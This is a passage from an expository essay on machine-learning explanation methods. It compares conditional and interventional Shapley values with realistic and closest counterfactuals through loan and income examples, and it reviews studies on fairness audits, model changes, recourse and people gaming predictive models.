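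The phrase "true to the data" overstates what conditional values show, though. They give credit to every gene correlated with a causal one, including genes that have no effect on the response. *FADO* (2026) emphasises that both versions explain a fitted model's predictions and that neither identifies the process that produced the data. Conditional values can even credit a feature that has no association with the outcome. In the suppressor models of Wilming and colleagues, knowing the noise feature alone does not change the expected score, but it does once we know the other feature, so the noise feature's average contribution is generally not zero. Michiels and colleagues also dispute the label, because conditional values still depend on the model and so should count as true to both the model and the data.

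Chen and colleagues also tried changing the model instead of the explanation. They replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, whose penalty tends to spread weight across correlated genes. Interventional values for Elastic Net recovered more causal genes than those for Lasso, and did about as well as conditional values for Lasso. Calculating the conditional values had taken six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

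*Counterfactual Training* offers the same option for counterfactuals, and it works well for finding genes because the Lasso model isn't used to make decisions about people. But a bank can't explain a refusal by training another model that is easier to explain, because the applicant was refused by the original one.

### The debate in 2026

In recent work, most authors agree with Chen and colleagues that the two versions suit different questions. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) recommends the conditional version for finding which features carry information about the prediction in the population, and the interventional version for finding the effect of changing them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of 105 works that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and ask authors to report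 theirs.

Both versions can fail badly when features depend on each other. For malware detectors, *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that the interventional version then always queries the classifier on data with an unrealistic distribution. It also proves that when the conditional version credits a feature the classifier never uses, the credit's sign can reverse from one dataset to another.

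There is little evidence that the choice between conditional and interventional Shapley values helps people make better decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, review cases with different Shapley explanations or with none. Across 3,735 reviews, no version reliably improved accuracy. With conditional values, the odds that participants reported higher confidence were 1.58 times as high as without an explanation, but their accuracy was unchanged. With interventional values, the odds were 1.11 times as high, a difference that could be chance. Participants rated as clearest a version that fills in each unknown feature separately, ignoring all correlations. Realistic queries evidently did not make the explanations clearer to these participants, though they were reviewing other people's cases rather than asking about decisions made about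 themselves.

### How far the comparison with counterfactuals goes

Both disputes are about which inputs an explanation may use to query the model. Interventional values and closest counterfactuals allow any input, while conditional values and on-manifold counterfactuals require an estimate of what real cases look like. *RelShap* (2026) describes a compromise by Taufiq and colleagues that resembles a density constraint even more closely. The compromise method intervenes on the features as the interventional version does, but uses a second classifier to discard any query outside the region of real cases, so the result may depend on how good that classifier is.

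The Dummy axiom has a counterpart too. Suppose the bank's model ignores deposits and approves anyone with an income of at least 1. The closest counterfactual for the average applicant is (1, 0), because changing deposits would only add distance. The most probable approved profile is (1, 0.99), which suggests that deposits matter.

*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) lists several differences between the two kinds of explanation. Shapley values divide the model's numerical output completely among the features, giving each one a score. A counterfactual only has to reach a different decision, and it does not rank the features it changes.

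An attribution averages over many queries, whereas a counterfactual gives the person a single profile, and this difference matters more for the manifold question. A small off-manifold pocket has little influence on an average, but a counterfactual that lands in one becomes the applicant's target. The case for avoiding off-manifold inputs is therefore stronger for counterfactuals that people will act on. But the applicant can see the profile and notice that it looks odd, while the strange queries behind an interventional value never appear in the explanation.

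The two kinds of explanation can also complement each other. Sundararajan and Najmi propose comparing the applicant with one chosen profile, the baseline, instead of with the whole population. For a refused applicant, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change. A bank could also use a realistic counterfactual as the baseline. For the applicant at (0, 0) and the most probable approved profile at (0.97, 0.94), the explanation would show that the higher income raises the score by 1.94 points and the higher deposits lower it by 0.94. The applicant would get a realistic target and also learn that the higher deposits count against them. It is uncertain whether people would use such an explanation well. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, a version with counterfactuals as baselines raised participants' confidence about as much as conditional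 values did, and again left their accuracy unchanged.

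## An income model's dependence on sex: what each kind of explanation can miss

Supporters of conditional Shapley values warn that interventional values can hide a model's reliance on sex or race. Supporters of interventional values warn that conditional ones hide which features the model reads. A small invented example shows that both warnings are justified.

### Two models that agree on every real case

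Suppose that in some country every man has done military service and no woman has. Two income models each take two inputs, sex (1 for a man) and service (1 for someone who has served), which are equal for everyone in the country. Model A predicts a high income for men and a low one for women, and ignores service. Model B predicts a high income for people who have served and a low one for people who haven't, and ignores sex. The models agree about everyone in the country, but they would disagree about a woman who had served or a man who hadn't. For the woman, A would predict a low income and B a high one.

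For a man, both models predict 1, which is ½ above the average. Model A behaves like the example of Janzing and colleagues, in which the conditional version credited an unused feature. The table adds model B:

| Model | Interventional: sex | Interventional: service | Conditional: sex | Conditional: service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reads sex | ½ | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| B, reads service | 0 | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |

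The interventional values show which input each model uses, but computing them requires querying the model about men who have not served. The conditional values never use such profiles, but are the same for both models.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues state the general point in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. On-manifold explanations query a model only where there are data, so two models that agree there get the same explanation. If the features obey an exact relation, there are infinitely many such models. Suppose that deposits always equal income in the bank example. Every score of the form

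x1 + a · (x1 − x2)

then gives each real applicant the same result, because the bracket is zero. With a = 0 the model ignores deposits, with a = 1 it is the bank's model, 2·x1 − x2, and with a = −2 it is the version with the weights swapped. For an applicant at (1, 1), the interventional values are 1 + a for income and −a for deposits. The conditional values are ½ and ½ for every a.

Frye and colleagues count this as an advantage. They want an explanation to reflect how much a model depends on the information in a feature, and the same information can reach the model through several inputs.

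### The census experiment

Frye and colleagues illustrate the advantage with records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. Two neural networks used 13 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both had a test accuracy of 85%, and they made the same prediction in 98.5% of cases. Frye and colleagues averaged the Shapley values over many people to estimate how much of each network's accuracy came from each feature. For one network, the interventional value for sex, which they call "off-manifold", was zero. The on-manifold values were similar for both networks.

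This network gives nearly everyone the same prediction as the other one. Other entries in a census file, such as whether someone is listed as a husband or a wife, can reveal a person's sex, so the zero alone is not enough for an auditor to conclude that sex plays no part in the network's predictions.

The zero is accurate in a narrower sense, because changing only the entry for sex hardly affects this network's output. The networks differ in this respect, but their on-manifold values are similar and don't show it. A regulator who forbids models from using the entry for sex would need to know about the difference.

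Kumar and colleagues call this disagreement the indirect influence debate. In redlining, where a neighbourhood serves as a proxy for race, an attribution that credits race is a useful warning even though the model does not use race directly. But a conditional attribution would also credit sex in a model that uses only working hours, if men in the data work longer hours. The conditional value cannot show whether the model uses a feature as a proxy for sex or because it predicts income in its own right.

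Conditional values can also understate the role of sex, because they depend on which features the file lists. If nine other features match sex exactly, its value in the invented example falls to 0.05. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model can differ for this reason.

The census result is also less exact than the theory. At a rate of 1.5%, the networks would disagree about roughly 700 of the 49,000 people, and if most of those were women, the networks would differ in how their predictions depend on sex. The on-manifold values are also estimates, which Frye and colleagues obtained by filling in the unknown features with a generative model. A second method, which trains a network to predict the model's output directly from incomplete profiles, was more accurate on the same data, with a mean squared error of 0.0250, compared with 0.0300 for the generative model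 and 0.0344 for the off-manifold method.

The choice of software may determine which kind of Shapley value an auditor sees. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. But recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models, default to the interventional version, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*.

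### Outliers and retrained models

Frye and colleagues also argue that off-manifold values are often wrong. To test this, they generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In a normal case, all 20 features are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that are outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, classified every case correctly.

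A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five abnormal features the five largest Shapley values. About a quarter of the off-manifold explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level, and two thirds failed at the highest. The on-manifold explanations failed far less often. In one off-manifold explanation, a normal feature got a larger Shapley value than three of the abnormal ones.

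The errors arise because the off-manifold method combines features from different cases. Joining a case full of zeros to one full of ones produces a new outlier, so the method tries to establish what makes a case abnormal by comparing it with profiles that are often abnormal too. Frye and colleagues blame the model's uncontrolled behaviour off the manifold, where it is "untrained and potentially wildly misbehaved", but that can't be the whole explanation here, since the detector is right to flag a profile that mixes zeros and ones.

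The on-manifold method had an advantage it would lack in practice. Frye and colleagues had written the formulas that generated the data, so they could fill in unknown features from the exact distribution, even for outliers. With real data, they would have to estimate that distribution, and for a rare case they would have few similar cases to learn from.

Frye and colleagues' other check used drug-consumption survey data, with a random forest that used ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the answers and used Shapley values to divide the gain in accuracy among the answers. The results agreed with the original forest's on-manifold Shapley values.

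The mathematics explains why. If a model outputs the true probability of the outcome y, the conditional version gives

v(S) = E[p(y | X) | X_S = x_S] = p(y | x_S)

The right-hand side no longer contains the model, so the check is good evidence that on-manifold values measure how well each feature predicts the outcome. It is weaker evidence that they explain this particular forest, because any other model with the same probabilities would also have passed.

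Off-manifold averages can also have a misleading sign. In another constructed dataset, two features represent disease severity and treatment intensity, and the outcome is death. Severely ill patients get more treatment, so treatment predicts death, although it slightly lowers the risk among equally ill patients. The off-manifold value for treatment was negative, as if the feature made the model less accurate, while the on-manifold value was positive. This is a fair objection to using off-manifold values to measure a feature's contribution to accuracy, but a patient can't learn from a positive value whether treatment raises or lowers the predicted risk.

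### When the inputs change

A model also has to make predictions for people unlike those in its data. If the country starts conscripting women, model A will still predict low incomes for women who have served, while model B will predict high ones. The conditional values computed before the reform are identical for the two models, so they don't reveal this difference. The interventional values show which model would respond to the reform.

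Models often perform equally well on existing data but differ elsewhere. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by D'Amour and colleagues that predictors with the same accuracy on held-out data can diverge in stress tests. According to *A 6 or a 9?* (2025), training with a different random seed can be enough to cause such differences. Models with equal accuracy can also disagree on individual cases, but developers often check only accuracy before choosing between them.

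However, interventional values do not predict how a model will respond to any particular change, because they average over all combinations of known and unknown features, including some that no reform will produce. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data of a person who has never married but is listed as a husband. A developer who expects women to be conscripted would do better to query the model directly about women who have served. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* develops a related test for causal models, which looks for the cheapest intervention on which two candidate models disagree.

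Most recent research on explanations and changing data addresses a different problem, how to notice or account for a change after it has happened. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compare a model's Shapley values on old and new inputs. They train a second classifier to tell the two sets of explanations apart, and if it does no better than chance, they conclude that the model is using its inputs as before. In one test, they raised the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.2 without changing either feature's own distribution. Statistical tests of each feature separately found no difference, but tests of their Shapley values did.

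This does not show that on-manifold values are better at detecting change. Mougan and colleagues use a version of TreeSHAP that they describe as observational, but Frye and colleagues found in the drug experiment that this version roughly follows the off-manifold values. The method also works only after the new inputs have arrived. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) adds that without new outcomes, nobody can detect a change in how the features relate to the outcome.

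*ShapShift* (2026) explains changes in a model's average prediction by attributing them to shifts in the make-up of particular subgroups. The method performed well on hundreds of real changes in US census data. A bank whose applicants have changed could use it to explain why its loan model now approves more people, but not to predict how the model will treat a new kind of applicant.

Explanation methods that learn from data may become outdated. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that an explainer fitted to a small network's original inputs became steadily less faithful as the inputs shifted. That explainer describes the network's internal activity rather than its input features, but conditional values and on-manifold counterfactuals also depend on an estimate of the data distribution. With an old estimate, the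 newly conscripted women would be classed as unrealistic.

### Unusual people and auditors

Now suppose that one woman volunteered for military service before the reform. Model A predicts 0 for her and model B predicts 1, so the two models can no longer have the same conditional values. To calculate these values, we need the expected prediction for a woman, which is 0 in the existing data, and for someone who has served, which is 1.

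| Model | Prediction | Interventional: sex | Interventional: service | Conditional: sex | Conditional: service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reads sex | 0 | −½ | 0 | −¾ | ¼ |
| B, reads service | 1 | 0 | ½ | −¼ | ¾ |

The conditional values now distinguish the models, but they would mislead her. For model B, they indicate that her sex lowered the prediction, although B would have predicted the same for a man who had served. They reflect what her sex and service usually imply about a person, and those implications do not hold for her.

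An auditor may want to know what a model would predict if a person's sex were different and everything else stayed the same. Conditional values cannot answer this, so the auditor needs to run the model on the changed profile, even though that profile may well be off-manifold. The auditor should treat the prediction with caution if the model had no similar cases to learn from.

Kumar and colleagues also note that someone who controls a model can deliberately use its off-manifold behaviour to make interventional explanations misleading.

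### Restricting the queries to the manifold

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, call their compromise between the two versions ManifoldShap. It averages the model's output over only those interventional profiles that fall inside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_U) | (x_S, X_U) ∈ Z]

The region can contain every profile above a density threshold, or the densest profiles that together cover a chosen share of the data. The method only has to determine which profiles belong to the region, so it does not need the conditional distribution for every subset of features.

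The method's advantage is stability. If two models differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, their values of v(S) also differ by at most δ, because v(S) is an average over Z. Taufiq and colleagues prove that among all averages with this guarantee, theirs is as close as possible to the interventional distribution. Conditional values lack this guarantee because a few real cases lie outside Z, and a large enough change to the model there can alter the average by any amount.

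Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on a model with two features that had a correlation of 0.85. The model used only the first feature, so the second should never have ranked as more important. It ranked first in none of the 500 cases with interventional values, 4% with ManifoldShap and more than 30% with conditional values. They then changed the model so that it also used the second feature, but only outside a region meant to cover 99.9% of the data. The second feature now ranked first in more than half of the cases with interventional values, compared with about 10% with ManifoldShap. In theory, ManifoldShap's share should hardly have changed, so the increase probably comes from errors in estimating the region.

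The 4% shows a drawback of the method, which guarantees a value of zero for an unused feature only under extra conditions. One condition is that the region's limits for each feature do not depend on the other features, and strong correlations violate it. In the military example, the region contains only men who have served and women who have not. Once the method discards all other profiles, only the conditional values of ¼ and ¼ remain.

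The income-and-deposits example gives nearly the same result. Let Z contain all profiles in which the gap between income and deposits is at most three standard deviations, which covers 99.7% of applicants. For the applicant at (1, 1), the restricted values are 0.59 for income and 0.41 for deposits. The conditional values were 0.515 and 0.485, and the interventional values were 2 and −1. The restriction makes the value for deposits positive, even though the model gives deposits a negative weight. A larger region would bring the values closer to the interventional ones, but it would also mean querying the model on unusual profiles again. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of accuracy is worst when the manifold is sparse or has few dimensions, which is when the choice between conditional and interventional values matters most.

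They hold that a model's behaviour on the data manifold mainly characterises it. Someone who accepts this will think ManifoldShap correctly gives two models the same explanation if they agree throughout Z. Someone worried about conscripted women would reject the premise.

### What carries over to counterfactuals

On-manifold counterfactuals cannot distinguish models that agree on the data either. Suppose a lender approves people with a high predicted income and refuses a woman who has not served. The closest counterfactual is a man who has not served under model A, and a woman who has served under model B. The only on-manifold counterfactual under either model is a man who has served. Artelt and Hammer's theorem required classifiers to be right about the relevant profiles, but this result only requires them to agree, even if both are wrong.

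Frye and colleagues' complaint about hidden dependence also applies to counterfactual explanations. The output of one of the census networks hardly responds to the entry for sex, so the closest counterfactual would probably change other entries instead, even though the network treats men and women much as the other network does.

The outlier result does not carry over to closest counterfactuals in the same way, because a closest counterfactual is a single profile, not an average over combinations from different cases. Making an outlier look normal takes a smaller change to its five abnormal features than to the other fifteen, so the search would probably find some or all of those five.

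For an unusual applicant, the manifold constraint can make the required change larger than it needs to be. Suppose an applicant with an average income pays part of it into an account at another bank and is therefore at (0, −0.5). The bank's model gives a score of 0.5, and the bank refuses the application. Raising income alone by 0.25 would be enough for approval. The most probable approved profile, at (0.97, 0.94), requires raising income by 0.97 and deposits by 1.44, mostly to make the applicant resemble other people.

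Realistic counterfactuals can't distinguish models that differ only off the data manifold, but this helps the applicant if the bank replaces one such model with another. The closest counterfactual for the average applicant, (0.40, −0.20), scores 1 under the original model but only 0.40 under a replacement that uses income alone. If deposits always equal income, the realistic profile (1, 1) scores 1 under every model of the form x1 + a·(x1 − x2), so the applicant can aim for it without knowing which of these models the bank will use next year.

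In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) found a similar pattern in two credit datasets. They generated counterfactuals for one model and checked whether other models with nearly the same error rate would also approve them. Counterfactuals from a generative model were approved more often than those from two methods that look for small changes, except when they were generated for a random forest and tested on a linear model. The generative model's counterfactuals also required larger changes. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) cites later work in which counterfactuals on the manifold did not always remain valid when the model changed.

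In the credit data, one counterfactual was bad advice but useful evidence about the model. A 36-year-old applicant had paid 30 to 59 days late three times and more than 90 days late four times, but never 60 to 89 days late. The generative method recommended no late payments of any kind. One of the small-change methods, which works only on linear models, recommended one fewer payment in the 30-to-59-day range and two more in the 60-to-89-day range. Pawelczyk and colleagues reasonably object that this makes no sense as a recommendation. But a method that minimises total change would add late payments only if they helped the applicant, so the model presumably gave payments 60 to 89 days late a favourable weight. The bank's developers would want to know that, and they would not have learned it from the generative method's realistic counterfactual.

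## Loan advice that is followed: does realism make it work

Poyiadzi and colleagues defended the manifold constraint with two predictions about applicants who act on a counterfactual. If nobody has the recommended profile, the applicant may never reach it, or may reach it, get a loan and then default.

Advice can fail in four ways. The applicant may be unable to reach the recommended combination. They may make the recommended change but be refused again because it also altered something else in their file. The bank may have replaced its model in the meantime with one that refuses them. Or the bank may approve them even though they are no more likely to repay than before.

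Density is a poor guide to what an applicant can reach. A combination can be rare because it is impossible or because few people have had a reason to try it. In the income-and-deposits example, the closest counterfactual requires a very rare gap between income and deposits, yet an applicant with a second bank account could widen the gap quickly by having part of their salary paid into it. The most probable approved profile requires almost a full standard deviation more income, which a pensioner is unlikely to get. To find out what an applicant can change, the bank needs information about that applicant, for which data on other people are only a rough substitute.

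### What happens to deposits when income rises

The other three failures depend on what happens after the applicant acts. The score is again twice the income minus the deposits, and the bank approves a score of at least 1. The close correlation between the two features could have arisen in several ways. Income may drive deposits, because employers pay salaries into the account. Deposits may drive declared income, if an accountant works it out from the bank statements. Or a third factor, such as the turnover of the applicant's business, may drive both. The data look the same in all three cases, but the same action by the average applicant leads to different scores:

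| Action | Income drives deposits | Deposits drive income | A third factor drives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raise income by 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Raise deposits by 0.94 | −0.94 | 0.92 | −0.94 |

If income drives deposits, an applicant who raises income by 0.99 ends up at (0.99, 0.98) and gets the loan. The most probable approved profile, (0.97, 0.94), is close to that result but slightly too optimistic, because people who only just qualify tend to do so partly because their deposits are smaller than their income predicts. An applicant who raises income by exactly 0.97 scores 0.98 and narrowly misses the loan.

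But an applicant who takes the same profile as advice to raise deposits and moves savings into the account only lowers their score. The realistic profile therefore predicts the result of one action well but is bad advice for the other, and it doesn't show which action to take. If a third factor drives both features, raising income by 0.50 is enough, and the increase in the realistic profile is nearly twice what is necessary.

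Causal recourse, a method from Karimi and colleagues, addresses this problem by looking for the action that takes the least effort to win approval, once the action's side effects are included. Suppose income drives deposits, both features are equally hard to change, and the effort grows with the square of the change. The easiest action is then to earn 0.50 more and divert 0.50 of deposits to another bank. The applicant ends up at (0.50, 0), and the model approves, although this profile is far off the manifold, with a gap of 3.5 standard deviations. So a correct causal model can make off-manifold advice work, at least until the bank changes its model or asks about the diverted deposits.

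### When the bank replaces its model

Realism has its best experimental support for loan advice. In tests on credit data by Pawelczyk and colleagues, realistic counterfactuals were usually more likely than unconstrained ones to remain valid when the model changed. They also show that, with a perfect generative model, the on-manifold counterfactual is at most twice as far from the applicant as the closest counterfactual.

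The bound proved by Pawelczyk and colleagues assumes that the model approves the on-manifold point nearest to the closest counterfactual, but this assumption can easily fail. For example, if deposits always equal income, the on-manifold point nearest to (0.40, −0.20), the closest counterfactual, is (0.10, 0.10), which scores only 0.10 and is rejected. The nearest on-manifold profile that the bank approves is (1, 1), more than three times as far from the applicant as the closest counterfactual.

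Later tests make the benefit of realism look less certain. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) compared neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights or in a single training case. They tested both closest counterfactuals and methods that keep to the data, and found that counterfactuals failed on a near-identical network up to 94% of the time. Making the change larger did not reliably help. In all but one of their comparisons, the size of the change explained only about 5% of the variation in failure rates.

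Black and colleagues explain this geometrically. A linear model has one decision boundary, so moving further past it makes approval safer, but a deep network has many, and an applicant who moves away from one may approach another. They recommend looking for profiles that the network approves confidently and where its output changes slowly.

Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) give the clearest numbers in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*. One of their datasets is HELOC, which has about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home. They generated counterfactuals for one model, then trained 30 new models with additional data and another 30 on different data from the same source. The PPCEF method searches for realistic counterfactuals but does nothing to make them robust to model changes. RobX and BetaRCE start with the output of Growing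 Spheres, which searches for the nearest counterfactual, and move it until it seems stable.

Their own method, CROCE, combines both aims. It trains 40 models on resampled data and averages their predicted probabilities for each case. A generative model then learns what cases look like at each level of this average, and CROCE searches only at levels of at least γ. The table shows the results for neural networks. The distance from real cases is the average distance to the ten nearest training cases of the desired class, so a lower value means a more realistic counterfactual.

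| Method | Distance from real cases | Size of change | Still valid, models with added data | Still valid, models with different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF | 0.461 | 1.79 | 79.5% | 65.4% |
| RobX, default setting | 0.562 | 1.39 | 92.2% | 78.6% |
| BetaRCE | 0.671 | 1.86 | 92.7% | 79.2% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.7 | 0.437 | 2.20 | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.9 | 0.535 | 3.25 | 99.9% | 97.7% |

RobX's counterfactuals were less realistic than PPCEF's, involved smaller changes, and survived more often. With logistic regression, only 42% of PPCEF's counterfactuals survived in either test, compared with 43% of RobX's. When Kostrzewa and colleagues switched RobX to a more cautious setting, nearly all of its counterfactuals survived, but the average change grew from 1.30 to 4.68. These results show that realism is not enough to make counterfactuals survive, even when the new data come from the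 same source as the old. The comparison does not include a plain closest-counterfactual method, so it cannot show how much realism helps on its own.

The income-and-deposits example suggests why. The closest counterfactual and the most probable approved profile both score exactly 1. If the bank raises the required score to 1.1, it will refuse both. To stay approved after such a change, an applicant needs a margin above the original threshold, and requiring the profile to be realistic doesn't ensure one.

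Realism helps with a different kind of change, such as a switch to a model that ignores deposits and requires an income of 1. An applicant who aimed for a score of 1.1 with the realistic profile has an income of 1.07 and gets the loan. One who aimed for the same score by moving toward the closest counterfactual has an income of 0.44, and would have had to aim for a score of 2.5 to reach an income of 1. A margin protects against a shift in the boundary and realism protects against a model that treats unusual profiles differently, so it makes sense that CROCE does best by requiring both.

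*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues, 2021) is sometimes relevant to this debate, but it measures how much a counterfactual moves when the model stays fixed and the person's data changes slightly. On a dataset of wines, using softmax regression, a linear classifier, the median distance between the old and new counterfactuals was 10.16 for closest counterfactuals and 1.87 for plausible ones. For handwritten digits, the difference was much smaller, at 53.71 and 48.78. Artelt and colleagues regard this kind of stability as a matter of fairness, because two similar applicants should get similar advice.

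Some of that stability arises because the advice depends less on the applicant's data. In the Gaussian example, the most probable approved profile is (0.97, 0.94) for everyone, so it cannot change when the applicant's data do. The two applicants get the same target, but one may have to change much more to reach it.

### Approved, but no more likely to repay

An applicant can avoid all of these problems and still be a bad risk. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, a favourable prediction, from improvement, a favourable change in the actual outcome being predicted. Their example is a hospital that admits visitors without a test certificate if a model rates their risk of Covid as low. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops, which would improve the prediction without curing an infection, whereas vaccination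 would lower the actual risk.

They argue that a recommendation should aim for improvement, and that neither closeness nor approval by the current model is the right target. Let Y = 1 be the good outcome, such as repayment, x the person's present profile and a an action. The method looks for the cheapest action for which

P(Y = 1 after a, given x) ≥ γ

where γ is now the required probability of improvement. To estimate this probability, the bank needs to know how the features and the outcome cause one another. The individual version of the method requires the full set of causal equations. A version for groups of similar people requires only a diagram of what causes what, but assumes that no unrecorded factor influences several of the variables.

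Improvement does not automatically lead to approval, because the model might fail to recognise it. König and colleagues prove that if the model's average prediction after the action matches the true probability of improvement, the probability of approval is at least

(γ − t) / (1 − t)

where t is the predicted probability that the model requires for approval. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of the people who follow the advice get approval. For the group version, an ordinary model that predicts as well as possible meets this condition, provided that the new profiles lie where the model had training data. A requirement of realism therefore returns as an assumption of the proof, though it applies to the profile that the action produces.

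They tested the method in four simulated settings, two of them modelled on real problems. In one, an employer predicts programmers' skill from their education, experience and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding commits (recorded changes to code). The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or more work experience. In all three settings where people could easily game the model, the first two methods had improvement rates close to zero.

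The improvement-focused advice also held up better when the employer retrained the model on the same data, but it required more effort. The tests gave every method correct causal knowledge and assumed people followed the advice exactly. Few banks know the causal equations behind repayment, so the results are better evidence of how much that knowledge would help than of what a bank could achieve today.

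König and colleagues did not test counterfactuals with a manifold constraint, but their example suggests that such a constraint would not have prevented the gaming. Some programmers without a degree are very active on GitHub, so a profile with many commits and no degree can be realistic. It describes people who write a lot of code, but an applicant can imitate them with a program that adds commits every day.

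Realism blocks some gaming in the loan example, since a realistic counterfactual never recommends moving deposits elsewhere to raise the score. But the applicant could ask a friend to pay them a sham salary. Their declared income and deposits would rise together, so their profile would look ordinary, but they would be no more able to repay the loan.

### When many applicants follow the same advice

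If enough people game a model, the bank will notice that the model's predictions have worsened and retrain it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study this effect in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. They call a method of giving advice performatively valid if the retrained model also approves the people whom the original model approves after they follow the advice. This must hold whatever share of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice.

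Their main theorem assumes that no unrecorded factor influences several of the variables, and that the retrained model predicts as well as the new data allow. Under these assumptions, the advice can become invalid for only two reasons. It may tell people to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity when the outcome is skill. Or effects of the outcome may influence who gets advice and what it recommends, even if the advice is to change only causes.

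One example concerns patients in a closed psychiatric facility who apply to spend a day outside. The facility predicts how safe this is from a general score and a quick examination of the patient's mood. Suppose higher scores are safer and the model approves anyone whose two scores add up to at least 0. A patient with a general score of −1 and an examination score of 0 can get approval by changing their answers to score 1 on the examination. Under the distributions in the paper, about 8% of patients with that general score get at least 1 on the examination, so the new profile is unusual but not implausible. But once many patients have adjusted their answers, the examination predicts safety less well. The retrained model relies more on the general score and refuses patients whose general score is below 0.

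A second example shows that advice can fail even when it recommends a very common profile. Half of all job applicants have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified. The employer rejects applicants who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and advises them to get a degree. The degree helps, but these applicants have less autonomy (an unrecorded trait) than existing graduates, and only 18% of them become qualified. When they make up a fifth of the new data, the share of graduates who are qualified falls to 43%. The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree, although theirs was the most common profile in the original data. An improvement-focused method with the full causal equations would have calculated the 18% and recommended something else.

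König and colleagues identify two conditions, either of which keeps advice about causes alone valid. The first is that the unrecorded influences are new each time, like the weather on the day of the patient's outing. The second is that these influences enter the equations in a way that makes the new profile as informative about them as the old one. Linear equations with added noise meet the second condition.

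König and colleagues also ran simulations, including one based on real data about students' grades in the first year of college. When one third of the retraining data came from people who had followed the advice, acceptance fell by nearly 80% for ordinary counterfactuals and for causal recourse, but did not change for improvement-focused advice. The drop was this large partly because they made effects easier to change than causes in order to bring out the difference.

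In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (July 2026) turn to the bank's choice of model. They look for a stable model, one that the bank would obtain again if it retrained on data from people who had followed its advice. They assume a linear score, a known causal diagram with linear effects, and costs that grow with the square of the change. Under these assumptions, the best action is the same for every applicant.

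The experiments used simulated loan applications and records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. As people responded more strongly to the advice, an ordinary model's prediction error grew relative to the stable model's. The simulated loans also illustrate why advice needs a forecast. In one test, applicants could not change their savings directly, but changing other features, such as income, still changed their savings substantially.

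The study is weaker evidence about gaming than its topic suggests. Avasarala and colleagues measured prediction error and how much people changed, but not how much of that change was gaming. For the Taiwan data, they replaced the recorded defaults with probabilities from a logistic regression. Both outcome scores, as defined in the appendix, also seem to rise with the risk of default, although the theory treats higher scores as better. Unless this is just an error in the write-up, the simulated applicants were trying to look like worse borrowers.

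### Realism as a check on the forecast

The argument from advice supports a narrower use of the manifold constraint than its defenders propose. They apply the constraint to the target profile and leave the applicant to work out how to reach it. A bank that wants to give useful advice should first choose an action, then forecast the profile it would produce, and then check whether that profile is realistic. If the profile is far from all real cases, the bank has little reason to trust the model's approval, and the next model may well reject the applicant.

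In the income-and-deposits example, where income drives deposits, the bank could advise the applicant to raise income by 1.09 and tell them to expect deposits to rise by 1.08. The forecast profile is ordinary and scores 1.10, which leaves a margin for a stricter model. It would also pass under the replacement model that considers only income. The bank would never suggest raising deposits alone, because it forecasts a lower score for that action.

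This check requires more effort from the applicant, because diverting deposits would win approval under the current model with an income increase of only 0.50. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on how soon the applicant will reapply and how likely the bank is to change its model. An applicant who can reapply tomorrow under the same model may reasonably prefer the smaller change, but the case for a realistic forecast with a margin is much stronger for one who needs a year to raise their income. Even a realistic forecast does not establish that the higher income will make the applicant more likely to repay. The bank needs evidence about what causes default to establish that.

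## The Alien Zoo: what people learn from closest and from realistic counterfactuals

The simulated applicants in tests of loan advice always understand the advice and follow it exactly, but researchers have seldom checked how real people respond to counterfactuals. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) cites a survey of 100 studies of counterfactual methods, in which 21% of the studies included an evaluation by users and only 7% compared different methods.

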